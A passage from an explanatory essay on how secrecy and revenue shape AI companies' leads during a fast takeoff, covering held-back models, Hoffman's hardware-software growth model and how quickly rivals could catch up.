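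Companies have begun to hold some models back, which limits these leaks. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic let partners in a programme called Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. This was meant to protect software, but it also delays anyone who hopes to learn from the model. If the leader's best internal model were three months ahead of its best public one, a measured lag of four months would really be seven. This would raise the leader's advantage from 2 to 3.4 times if the doubling time were four months, and from 16 to 128 times if it were one month.

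Because several companies may have unreleased models, a public ranking can't show whether the leader is weeks ahead of its nearest rival or has already begun to pull away.

### Secrecy and revenue

Like Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, an AI company that keeps its best tools private gives up the income it could earn by selling them. But if it sells access to its model, any customer could use that access to help train a rival's model.

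Ben Hoffman built a simple model of a project that must divide its effort between improving itself and earning money. The project's intelligence I depends on its hardware H, which it buys with its earnings, and its software S, which it writes for itself:

I = H<sup>u</sup> · S<sup>v</sup>

Each exponent is below 1, so adding only hardware or only software brings diminishing returns. The sum u+v works like the exponent p in Jones's equation, so growth approaches a singularity only if it is above 1.

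To grow as fast as possible, the project should put a share v/(u+v) of its effort into software and the rest into earning money for hardware. If the exponents u and v are equal, each gets half. The share doesn't depend on how much chips cost or whether they get cheaper over time. Borrowing can change it, because a project with enough outside money can use that to buy its chips and put all of its own effort into software.

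Hall had argued that a lone AI would do better to work as an accountant than to improve itself. In Hoffman's model, the AI usually does best by doing some of both.

Whether projects share their software matters more for a runaway. Hoffman reasoned that if they share or license it, anyone can put together a leading AI whenever it is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If they keep it secret, the best project could gain a large advantage. His formula shows how large the effect might be. If the exponents on hardware and software are both one half, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's hardware and software a hundredth as good has a hundredth of the leader's intelligence. Using the leader's software would raise that to a tenth.

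Hoffman assumes that secrecy costs nothing, but a company may have to give up sales to get it. Suppose that a company four months ahead withdraws its products and can no longer afford new chips. Its algorithms keep improving threefold a year, while its rivals' effective compute still grows tenfold a year. The rivals would catch up in less than eight months, unless losing access to the leader's ideas slowed them down. The company would lose part of its income even sooner. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that open models could now do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Customers who lost access to the best model could therefore switch to open models for many of these tasks.

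Secrecy costs a company much less revenue if the takeoff is short. A company that expected its AI's ability to double every week would lose one quarter's revenue over 13 doublings, and it could move the chips that had been serving customers to research. But it would have to be confident that the doublings were coming, because if progress stalled after the first few, it would have lost both its customers and its lead.
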